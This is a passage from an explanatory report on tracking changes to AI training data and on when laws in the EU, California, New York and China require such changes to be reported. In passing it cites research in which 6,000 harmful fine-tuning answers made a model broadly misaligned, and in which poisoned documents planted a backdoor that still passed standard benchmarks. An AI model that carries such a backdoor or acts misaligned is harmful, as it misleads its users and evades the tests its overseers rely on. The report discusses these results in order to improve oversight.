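| Source | Common Crawl, August 2026 | Vendor delivery, 3 October 2026 |
| Permission | robots.txt on the day of the crawl | Contract allows training |
| Cleaning | Web filter 12, deduplication 7 | Format check 3 |
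| Written by | Unknown | AI model; vendor won't name it |
| Status | Added | Added |

The 500 files of the licensed archive stay in the list, with the date and reason for their removal.

Two of the entries state that information is missing, as they should, because an empty field could mean either that there was nothing to report or that nobody asked. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance on software from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, includes explicitly marking unknown information among its major updates. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) reports that public information about a dataset's origins can be wrong or missing, and that staff often have to track down the details by hand. A developer can make disclosure a condition of buying data. If the vendor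 still refuses, marking the field "unknown" at least alerts reviewers to check the file more closely.

A program then compares the hashes in the two manifests. It finds 19,500 unchanged files, 3,001 new ones and 500 removed. Grouped by source, the comparison looks like this:

| Source | Version 1 (trillion tokens) | Version 2 (trillion tokens) | Share in version 1 | Share in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
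| Web | 14 | 17 | 70% | 75.56% |
| Synthetic text | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5% | 11.11% |
| Code | 2 | 2 | 10% | 8.89% |
| Scientific PDFs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.75% | 4.22% |
| Licensed archive | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Post-training data | 0.05 | 0.050003 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| Total | 20 | 22.500003 | 100% | 100% |

To sum up the shift in one number, the developer can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of shares:

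JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

- pᵢ is the share of source i in version 1, and qᵢ is its share in version 2.
- mᵢ is the average of the two shares.
- Σ means adding up the results for all the sources. A source with a share of zero adds nothing to that sum.

The score is 0 if the two mixtures are identical and 1 if they have no source in common. For the licensed archive, p is 0.025, q is 0 and m is 0.0125. Since p is twice m and log₂ of 2 is 1, the archive adds 0.025 to the first sum and nothing to the second. Across all six sources, the first sum is 0.00838 and the second is 0.01945. The score is half their total, or 0.0139.

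Most of that score comes from removing the archive. Removing only the archive would give 0.0126, while adding only the web text would give 0.0014. The archive was a sixth of the size of the new crawl, but the measure is far more sensitive to losing a source than to growth in one that was already large. This makes it useful for detecting lost languages or publishers.

The measure misses the fine-tuning examples. Including them lowers the score by about 7 billionths, because post-training data regains a tiny part of the share it lost to the new web text. Measuring post-training data separately hardly helps. Even if the developer gave car maintenance its own category, 3 million new tokens among 50 billion would score only 0.00003. Comparing hashes, however, lists the new file on a separate line. Staff could still overlook one line among 3,001, so it makes sense to sort the list by training stage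 and have someone read every addition to post-training.

### When the weights change

The example assumes that the developer samples every source in proportion to its size, but many developers don't. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) defines a data mixture as a list of shares that add up to 1. If source i has share pᵢ, a training run of R tokens draws pᵢ × R of them from that source, however large it is. A developer could therefore double the share of code without changing any files. The Merkle root would stay the same unless the developer had also hashed the list of shares.

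Chen and colleagues, who worked on Olmo 3, report that they repeatedly added, removed, revised and divided datasets while building the Olmo models. Dividing a dataset causes a particular problem for the record because it changes the list of shares without changing any text. In one experiment, they split a web dataset into 24 topics. A developer would have to sort the old version into the same topics before calculating a divergence.

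Adding one dataset can also change the weight of every other dataset, because developers often recalculate the whole mixture by training many small models on different mixtures. Chen and colleagues tested a method that keeps the proportions among unaffected sources and recalculates the rest. Over five updates, ending with 64 groups of data, it kept 95 percent of the gains from full recalculation with 74 percent fewer small training runs. It would also make the record easier to read, since fewer weights would change without an obvious reason.

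### Who approved it, and which model used it

For each change, the company logs who asked for it, who approved it, the reason and any tests it ran. In the example, the log would name the lawyer who ended the archive's licence and the engineer who bought the car advice. IBM has a clearance process for new datasets, in which it documents their history, applies controls and sets rules for their use.

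The developer can make changes to the log detectable by including the hash of each entry in the next one, as in the training ledger that *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* proposes. If someone altered an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. This protects the record but doesn't prove that the company trained the model on the listed data, which requires a proof of training data.

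The last step is to connect the data version to the model. For every training run, the *Wieszcz-XIX* team saved the settings, the hashes of the data files and training script, and the starting number for the random choices made during training. It also hashed each saved copy of the model. The data mixture for the K2 Team's largest model changed partway through pre-training, so its record would need both data versions and the point in training when the switch happened.

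*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, extends the chain of records to the model in use. The team wrote a manifest at five stages: continued pre-training, fine-tuning, conversion to a standard file format, deployment and testing. It stored one copy of each manifest in a central registry and another beside the files the manifest described, so the record would survive if the registry failed. If users of a model tracked this way reported strange advice about cars, staff could trace the deployed copy back to the data version and then to the new files.

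### Data that other models wrote

A record that names only the model that generated each synthetic file leaves out any earlier model whose output that model may have been trained on. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) notes that developers mostly make post-training datasets by reworking existing ones.

To measure how long these chains are, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, 2026) built ModSleuth, an AI system that reads a model's public papers, dataset descriptions and code, finds the models and datasets it depends on, and then does the same for each of those. In four model releases with unusually good documentation, ModSleuth found chains of up to eight steps.

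One chain starts with SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. Its description lists a maths dataset called FineMath. FineMath's description lists a classifier, a small program that chose which web pages to keep. According to the classifier's description, it was trained on ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Llama therefore influenced which maths SmolLM3 was trained on, though it didn't write any of it, and SmolLM3's description doesn't mention this influence. Llama's licence forbids using the model's output to improve most other language models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues regard it as an open question whether that ban covers ratings.

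This kind of influence is much more common than copying another model's weights. Adhikesaven and colleagues counted 1,654 verified links. In 28 of them, one model started from another's weights, while in 350, a model or dataset had helped to generate, filter, rewrite or otherwise process training data. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did much of the checking, so some links may be wrong. But the true total is probably higher, because ModSleuth can find only what developers have published. The developers themselves hadn't known about some of the links.

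Companies that don't declare their data sources risk disputes like the one in 2026 over distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of output from leading American models to train Chinese rivals (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In July, China's commerce ministry made the opposite accusation, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

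Public records partly support the ministry's claim. According to NVIDIA's description of a maths dataset it used for its Nemotron models, two Qwen models from Alibaba and a DeepSeek model generated the data. But NVIDIA disclosed this openly, and the disclosure provides no evidence about American companies that keep their data secret.

An internal record depends on staff entering such sources honestly. A company could test this by comparing its manifests with its payments to other AI developers, since an account used to generate millions of answers should match an entry. This kind of check doesn't work for AI-written text that arrives in a web crawl, because the developer may not know it is there. Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, argue that synthetic data could weaken regulation based on either training data or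 computing power, and the SmolLM3 chain makes this plausible for training data.

### Which formats record changes

A company can design its own manifest, but vendors, customers and regulators need a format they can all read. Timnit Gebru and colleagues made an early attempt at one in 2018, when they proposed the datasheet for datasets, a questionnaire about why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and who will maintain it. The answers describe the dataset at the time of writing, although one question covers plans for updates. Adhikesaven and colleagues call datasheets "too flat" for data that has passed through several models.

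Another approach is to keep a bill of materials, as manufacturers do. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two widely used SBOM standards, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security group OWASP. It argues that ordinary SBOMs don't suit AI well, because an AI system also depends on the history of its data and is trained repeatedly. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) lists several proposed replacements, including DataBOM and AIBOM, but none of the AI-specific ones is a formal standard yet.

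Governments have started to fill the gap. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The group asks for ten facts about each dataset, including its hash, origin, licence and sensitivity. It asks for a version number and date for each model, but not for each dataset. For synthetic data, it suggests describing "the methods used to create it", which a company could do without naming the model that generated the data. CISA's guidance, published two months later, doesn't cover elements specific to AI.

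A bill of materials describes the data at one moment and has a version number and a date. If a company issued a new one after every data update, a reader could find the changes by comparing hashes across versions. Issuing one only at each product launch would hide the updates made between launches.

The Data Provenance Standards, from the non-profit business group Data & Trust Alliance, describe a dataset as it passes between organisations. Nineteen companies wrote the first version, published in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists eight areas they cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. Lineage is the data's history, so the standards record some changes to an individual dataset, but none of the eight areas covers the dataset's weight in a training mixture. The standards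 body OASIS is developing a successor, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the draft to public comment until 12 June 2026.

The closest thing to a true log of changes is a proposal from medicine. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) proposes recording each cleaning step and training run as an event, linked to the data and code versions involved. The record is meant to help answer questions such as "What changed between two model versions that caused a performance regression?" A hospital could share the events and hashes without sharing patient records. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) also proposes using hashes, to link a bill of materials to its datasets without exposing the data.

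An event log would be the best format for internal use by the developer in the worked example. The developer could use the log to produce a bill of materials for each model release, and ask its vendors to supply the Data & Trust Alliance's fields with every delivery.

### What developers keep, and what it costs

The most detailed evidence about real records comes from open projects. Ettinger and colleagues published the contents of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture source by source, down to a synthetic maths dataset that made up 0.9 percent of it. But Adhikesaven and colleagues found differences between released data and the data used in training in the projects they studied. One of NVIDIA's published mixtures contains placeholders, which a separate script fills by fetching data from elsewhere. Unless the script names an exact version of that data, the same mixture could produce different data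 later.

Much less is public about the internal records of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their published lists of sources show that they track broad categories of data, but not whether they could list every file behind a particular model.

There is also little evidence on cost. IBM tested the Data & Trust Alliance's standards, which it helped write, on its own clearance process and reports that reviews became faster. It gives no figure and acknowledges that other improvements made at the same time contributed.

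Reconstructing a record afterwards takes a lot of work. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to trace dependencies by hand so that they could check ModSleuth's results. Even for a single model, they could not produce a reasonably complete list after many hours.

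## Deciding which changes must be reported

A developer with a good manifest can list everything that changed between two versions of its corpus. It then needs to know which changes to report to a regulator or the public. Laws settle this with a reporting trigger, a condition that requires a company to disclose an update or submit it for review.

In the worked update, a developer with 20 trillion tokens of training data added 3 trillion tokens of web text and 6,000 answers about car maintenance, and removed a licensed archive of 500 billion tokens. A rule requiring a notice for every changed file would produce 3,501 notices for this update, and 3,000 of them would describe near-identical slices of Common Crawl. The next crawl would add more, and the people who had to read the notices would soon start skimming them.

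Raising the trigger to 1 percent of the corpus, or 200 billion tokens, would prevent the excess reports. The web text and the archive would still have to be reported, but the car advice would be about 67,000 times too small, even though Wang and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on datasets of 6,000 bad answers. Lowering the trigger enough to include the car advice would bring back the excess reports, because each web file holds more than 300 times as many tokens. No size threshold solves both problems, so a trigger has to measure something besides the size of the change.

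### What a trigger can measure

A calendar trigger requires a company to report at fixed intervals. This makes it clear when a report is due and lets the regulator compare figures over time. But a company that changes its model the day after filing can wait until the next deadline to report the change.

A trigger based on the amount of new data is easy to apply because the company can look up the amount in its manifest. It suits publishers and others who want to know about large new sources, but it is nearly useless for finding poisoned documents or a small batch of harmful fine-tuning examples.

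Regulators often prefer to count computation, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The main argument for it, given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), is that one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. Companies also allocate computing power before a large training run begins, so they can report in advance. The Commission concedes that computation is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Like the amount of data, it also doesn't show whether the data is harmful, because training on 6,000 harmful answers takes no more computation than training on 6,000 harmless ones of the same length.

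A change in performance is closer to what people care about, and a rule based on it can cover a small dataset that has a large effect. But the company can only test for the effect after training, and it usually chooses the tests. Souly and colleagues' poisoned model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a clean one, so a rule based on those benchmarks would not have required a report.

Intended use often matters in product law as well. The Commission's guidelines cite an EU principle that a product may count as new after changes to its "original performance, purpose or type". This test can catch a chatbot that a company starts selling to hospitals without retraining it, which every trigger based on data would miss. It works less well for models that their developers already sell for almost any purpose, because few uses would be new. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm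 update, describes draft guidance under which a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The European Commission's rough test is whether a model took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Mayer Brown reports the same figure but dates the guidelines containing this test to 2026, so the Commission may have revised them since July 2025.

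Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of its training content on a fixed template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out when to update the summary. If a provider keeps training a model it has already released, and the new data "requires an update of the content of the Summary", it should publish a new version every six months, or sooner if the update is "materially significant". The notice doesn't define "materially significant".

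The six-monthly update is due only if the provider has trained on data that would change the summary, and a great deal of data wouldn't. The template has three bands for the total amount of text, with the top band covering everything above 10 trillion tokens, and it doesn't require the data mixture. A developer could therefore go from 11 trillion tokens to 40 trillion, or double the share of code, without changing its answers on either point. Almost any new crawl would change the field for the latest month in which the developer collected data. It would be hard to call a new month materially significant, so that correction can presumably wait for the six-monthly version.

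The clause also covers only additional data, so a provider that deletes a source from its corpus and goes on selling the same model doesn't have to update anything. That makes some sense, since the model retains what it learned from the deleted text, but the former owner of the text gets no notice of the deletion.

The same data update can lead to very different duties, depending on an engineering decision about whether to continue training the existing model or start again. The Commission counts a model's "lifecycle" from its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, a provider's own later development never creates a new model, however much computation it takes. But if the provider starts a fresh pre-training run on the updated corpus, the result is a new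 model and needs a summary by the day it goes on the market.

#### When someone else modifies the model

Another company that modifies the model can become a provider itself, with its own summary to publish. This happens if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The European Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses computation "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

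The Commission chose a share over a fixed amount of computation because training a larger model on the same text takes more computation. A fixed amount would cover modest changes to large models but miss drastic changes to small ones.

A common rule of thumb shows how high the bar is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations in training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Suppose the model in the worked example has a trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold for a modifier is 4 × 10²⁵. Another company that trained the model on the 3 trillion new web tokens would use 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 15 percent of the original, and would not become a provider. To reach the threshold with car advice alone, it would need about 13 billion answers instead of 6,000.

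The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and places extra safety duties on its provider, once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The company in this example would use nearly twice that many operations on its modification and still fall outside the rules for providers. But the guidelines set a different threshold for a modifier that can neither know nor estimate how much computation the original training used. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the same modification would exceed it more than five times over. Oddly, the rules for providers would therefore apply to the company if the original developer had kept its figure secret, but not if the developer had published it.

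Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines leave open whether successive modifications should be added together. Three rounds of 15 percent would each fall under the threshold but total 45 percent, well over it.

The rules may also miss data that companies use to fine-tune a model through its developer's online service. The Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would often make the developer the modifier. But the template's section on user data excludes data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for specific purposes. A customer's 6,000 car answers could therefore be far too few to make the customer a provider and also be missing from the developer's summary.

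The Commission defends the one-third rule as "primarily forward-looking" and accepts that few modifications may meet it today. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork, but it is a weak way to find out about risky changes, because the changes that researchers have shown to be dangerous are tiny.

#### Notices and enforcement

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training computation reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Later training counts toward the total, so a provider just below the threshold has to keep counting as it updates the model. Once a model has passed the threshold, the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission again after further training, but it must keep assessing systemic risk.

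Providers must also keep technical documentation up to date throughout a model's lifecycle and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on request. A careful company would mention the car advice in that documentation, but the AI Office would see it only if it asked.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, so some widely used models may not yet have one to update. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says that enforcement starts with technical discussions and that the Office uses its formal powers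 only if those fail. Companies may learn what "materially significant" means during those discussions.

### California, New York and China

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI offered to the public to post documentation about their training data before they release a system or a "substantial modification" of one. AGORA's database of AI laws, in its entry *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), gives the law's definition of that term as a "new version, new release, or other update" that "materially changes its functionality or performance", including through retraining or fine-tuning. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, although Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it.

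This trigger depends on a change's effects, so 6,000 examples can set it off as easily as 3 trillion tokens. It also has no computation threshold and applies to any company that substantially modifies a system for public use, so a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model can have duties in California and none in the EU. The law's weak point is that it sets no test for "materially". A developer that checks its updated model only on questions about cars could conclude in good faith that nothing else had changed.

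SB 53, also from California, deals with catastrophic risk. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their risk assessments in the report. They must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, summarizing the risks from their internal use of models.

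SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer in effect decides for itself which changes to report. Its published safety framework must describe how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, partly so that outsiders can verify who is covered. The law doesn't list "substantially modified" for review, although that term needs it most.

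OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, never uses the phrase. Its closest equivalent is the rules for updating reports on models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined", for instance because further post-training changed the model's capabilities. Every six months, it will decide whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer.

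These rules are sensible for managing risk and cover behaviour as well as size. But an outsider can't use them to predict which updates would lead to a new report in California. The exception for a model about to be replaced could also let a real change go unreported during the model's last few weeks on sale.

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) proposes a federal law under which developers would revise their published test results "if models are substantially modified". If Congress adopted the phrase without defining it, developers across the country would face the same uncertainty about which changes count.

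SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the same trigger of a new or substantially modified frontier model.

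China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the authorities. Earlier rules, written for recommendation algorithms, give these providers ten working days to report any change to the information they filed. Whether a change must be reported therefore depends on how much detail the original filing contained.

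In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements that add two checks for providers to carry out themselves. Providers should repeat their own security assessment after "important" updates to a model. They should also sample each new source of data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. The second check examines the data itself before any training, which none of the American triggers do. But the limit is a percentage, so 250 poisoned documents in a large crawl would fall well below it.

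### One update under every rule

Suppose the developer in the worked example continues training its existing trillion-parameter model on the new web text and the car advice, deletes the licensed archive from its corpus, and releases the result as an update. The table shows what each rule would require. The row on the one-third threshold is for the case in which a different company made the changes.

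| Rule | Adding 3 trillion tokens of web text | Adding 6,000 car-maintenance answers | Removing the 500-billion-token archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Update within six months, or sooner if "materially significant" | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| EU one-third threshold | Not met (15%) | Not met (0.000015%) | Not met (no training) |
| EU notice at 10²⁵ operations | No new notice, since the model is already over the line | No new notice | No new notice |
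| California AB 2013 | New documentation if performance changes materially | New documentation only if the developer finds a material change | Nothing until the developer retrains |
| California SB 53 | Depends on the company's own test | Depends on the company's own test | Nothing until the developer retrains |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Depends on what counts as "substantially modified" | Depends on what counts as "substantially modified" | Nothing until the developer retrains |
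| China's filing rules | New filing if the filed information changes | Probably nothing, unless the developer considers it an important update | New filing only if the original named the archive |

The new web text is the easiest part of the update for a reporting rule to cover. It comes from Common Crawl, which the EU template treats as a publicly available dataset. Providers must name any such dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type used for training, and the new crawl would be about 15 percent even if all the web text, code and scientific PDFs were public. But the web text is probably the least interesting part of the update, since adding more ordinary web text is unlikely to change the model's general abilities much.

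Most of the rules in the table would not require the developer to report the car advice. The developer already uses synthetic data, so its answer to that question on the EU summary doesn't change. A provider is supposed to name the models that generated its synthetic data, but in this case the vendor refuses to identify the model. The remaining rules, which are based on performance, work only if the developer tests for dishonesty or malice in conversations unrelated to cars. A developer that found broad misalignment would presumably fix the model before release, but if nobody tests for it, the misaligned model reaches the public without a report.

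No rule outside China would require the developer to report removing the archive, and China's rules probably wouldn't either. If the developer trained a new model from scratch on the updated corpus, the EU summary would reflect the removal only if the archive had been its only licensed source. The provider must state in the summary whether it has licensed data from rightsholders, and that answer would then change from yes to no. If it had a second licence, the answer would still be yes.

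Even a rule that does apply may not require developers to disclose much about the data. SB 53's transparency report has to cover a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with risk assessments for the largest developers, but it doesn't have to cover training data. A developer could decide that the 3 trillion new tokens were a substantial modification and publish everything the law requires without mentioning them.

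### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried a different solution to the same problem. It reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change normally needs another review. This process is poorly suited to software that improves as its maker collects more patient data. In December 2022 Congress therefore authorised *predetermined change control plans*, which let the FDA approve certain future changes along with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

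The guidance recommends three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

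For example, the maker of software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might plan to retrain it every year on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least as many cases as the old one, with no more false alarms, when tested on patients kept out of the training data. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application, but the plan doesn't permit the release of a version that fails. A version that also looks for broken ribs would be outside the plan and would probably need a new review.

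Under this approach, the company no longer has to judge afterwards whether a change was "material", because it and the regulator agreed on the limits beforehand. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes that the provider specified in its initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This provision will have little effect for a while because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for safety components in products. According to Mayer Brown, systems already in service by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, which gives their owners a reason to avoid large updates.

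A plan of this kind could work for a general-purpose developer's routine data changes. The developer and a regulator could agree that each new Common Crawl release may enter the corpus if it goes through the same version of the filters, if no language loses more than a set share, and if a small model trained on the new mixture scores within a set range. Developers already use small models to forecast the effects of a mixture. The developer would report only the crawls that did not meet these conditions, so the regulator would receive far fewer notices.

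Fine-tuning data is much harder to handle this way. The X-ray software has one job, and doctors can check its answers against what was wrong with the patient, but nobody can list every job a chatbot does. A plan for adding car-maintenance answers would naturally include tests on car maintenance, which would miss emergent misalignment on other subjects. The protocol would have to include broad tests of behaviour, and Domingues and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on which tests were chosen.

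A further weakness is that deliberate attacks could go undetected. Poisoned documents in an approved crawl would come from the approved source and pass through the approved filters, and a model with a backdoor would probably pass the agreed tests too.

Developers would also have less reason to take part. A device maker writes a plan to avoid filing a new FDA application for each change it covers. Neither the EU nor California requires approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so a plan would save its developer very little. Lawmakers could give developers a reason by requiring fewer reports from those with an approved plan, for example by letting them skip the six-monthly update for routine crawls.

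Even then, leaving post-training data out of the plan would be wise. There are far fewer post-training files than web files, so a developer could test the model after each addition on subjects unrelated to the new data. The developer could then report any addition that changed the results by more than an agreed amount. In the worked example, the developer would run one extra round of tests for one file.

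## Publishing summaries of training data

Outsiders rarely see a developer's manifest, so they usually have to rely on a public summary of the training data, which the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require. A publisher or researcher could save each summary and compare it with the next, but a change will show up only if developers have to give enough detail.

### What the EU template requires

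Every provider of a general-purpose model fills in the same form, even if it gives the model away. The first section covers the types of data in the whole corpus, the amount of each, the languages and the latest date of collection. The European Commission (2025) asks for these facts about the data "after pre-processing and before the training", so the amount is what remains after filtering. Repeated documents apparently count only once, so a developer that trains its model on the best documents seven times, as in an example from Ettinger and colleagues, would report the same amount as one that uses them once.

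Providers report the amount of data by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a corpus could grow almost 10,000-fold without changing the reported range. Providers may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate. These presumably include conversations with users, which accumulate every day.

The second section lists the sources. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission requires more detail about some sources than others. Providers must name large public datasets, but they have to name a private dataset bought from a data broker only if its use is already public knowledge. For websites they crawled themselves, they must name the crawler, give the dates and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. A large company that had crawled a million domains would therefore list 100,000. Small and medium-sized companies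 list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A newspaper can search the list for its own domain, so this field comes closest to showing publishers whether a company took their work.

In the third section, providers describe how they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. A provider that publishes no summary risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

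The form has no field for individual works, filter settings or anything the provider has removed since its last summary. But the Commission designed it mainly for people with rights to enforce, such as copyright holders, and calls it a "common minimal baseline" on its web page about the form. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company scraped her website, for example, doesn't need to know how much code the company used.

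A summary can isolate a change in one situation, when a provider bases a new model on one already on the market and trains it on different data. The new summary then needs to cover only the data used for the modification and refer to the original summary. For example, if a developer sold its car-maintenance model as a separate product, the 6,000 new answers would get their own summary, but if it released the model as an ordinary update, they would not be identifiable in a summary covering more than 20 trillion tokens.

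### What California requires

AB 2013 has no form. It lists 12 subjects that a developer must cover in a "high-level summary" on its website, and AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* gives the current text. The two sets of requirements overlap less than their similar aims would suggest:

| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
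| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones and a description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences from rightsholders | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names, dates and main domains | Nothing specific |
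| People's data | Products that supplied user data | Whether the datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market | Whether the developer used it |
| Copyright | Measures to respect opt-outs | Whether the datasets include protected material |
| Cleaning | Measures to remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
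| Dates | Latest collection date | Collection period and the dates of first use |

If a developer gave the date of first use for each dataset, a reader could pick out every dataset added since the last version. But the legislature replaced an early draft's requirement to describe each dataset with the high-level summary. Some developers may conclude that one collective description with one vague date is enough.

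The law doesn't define "high-level" either. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, a law firm's guide, leaves open whether a developer could comply by writing that it trained its model on "a large corpus of internet text and images". Some documentation is nearly that vague. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in what Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published about the training data for its model Inkling. The two paragraphs he chose as a fair summary mention "publicly available content obtained from the open internet" and datasets from third parties, without naming any.

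AB 2013 also sets no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. As of January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance on how much detail the law requires.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's seven-page EU summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. OpenAI ticked the top range for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video.

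Common Crawl is the only public dataset that OpenAI names, and the company doesn't say which releases it used. Each monthly crawl is a separate archive that anyone can search, so a publisher who knew the releases could check whether they contained its pages, though not whether those pages passed OpenAI's filters. A publisher can learn very little from the name "Common Crawl" alone, because the contents change so much from month to month.

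OpenAI lists no domains in the field for the main domains it crawled. It describes only categories, such as patent repositories, government resources, "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals", so a newspaper can't tell from this field whether its site was one of the main domains crawled.

The form has a yes-or-no question about licences from rightsholders. OpenAI ticked a third box, "Other", and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include rights to display content or access to archives. A developer that answered "Other" could leave its answer unchanged even after losing its only licensed archive.

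OpenAI's answer on synthetic data is more informative. It names three of the company's own models that generated training data, but also mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without identifying them. This omission matters for safety because traits can pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless.

OpenAI's EU summary gives "approximately March 2013 – May 2026" as the period in which it collected crawled data, but the company didn't exist until December 2015. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's California disclosure says it began collecting data around 2018. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the EU period may cover old pages that someone else archived.

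Some of the answers are useful. A website owner learns that the crawler is called GPTBot and can then block it. A ChatGPT user learns that OpenAI may train on their conversations, depending on their settings. Both could have found this out elsewhere on OpenAI's website.

#### One summary for every later release

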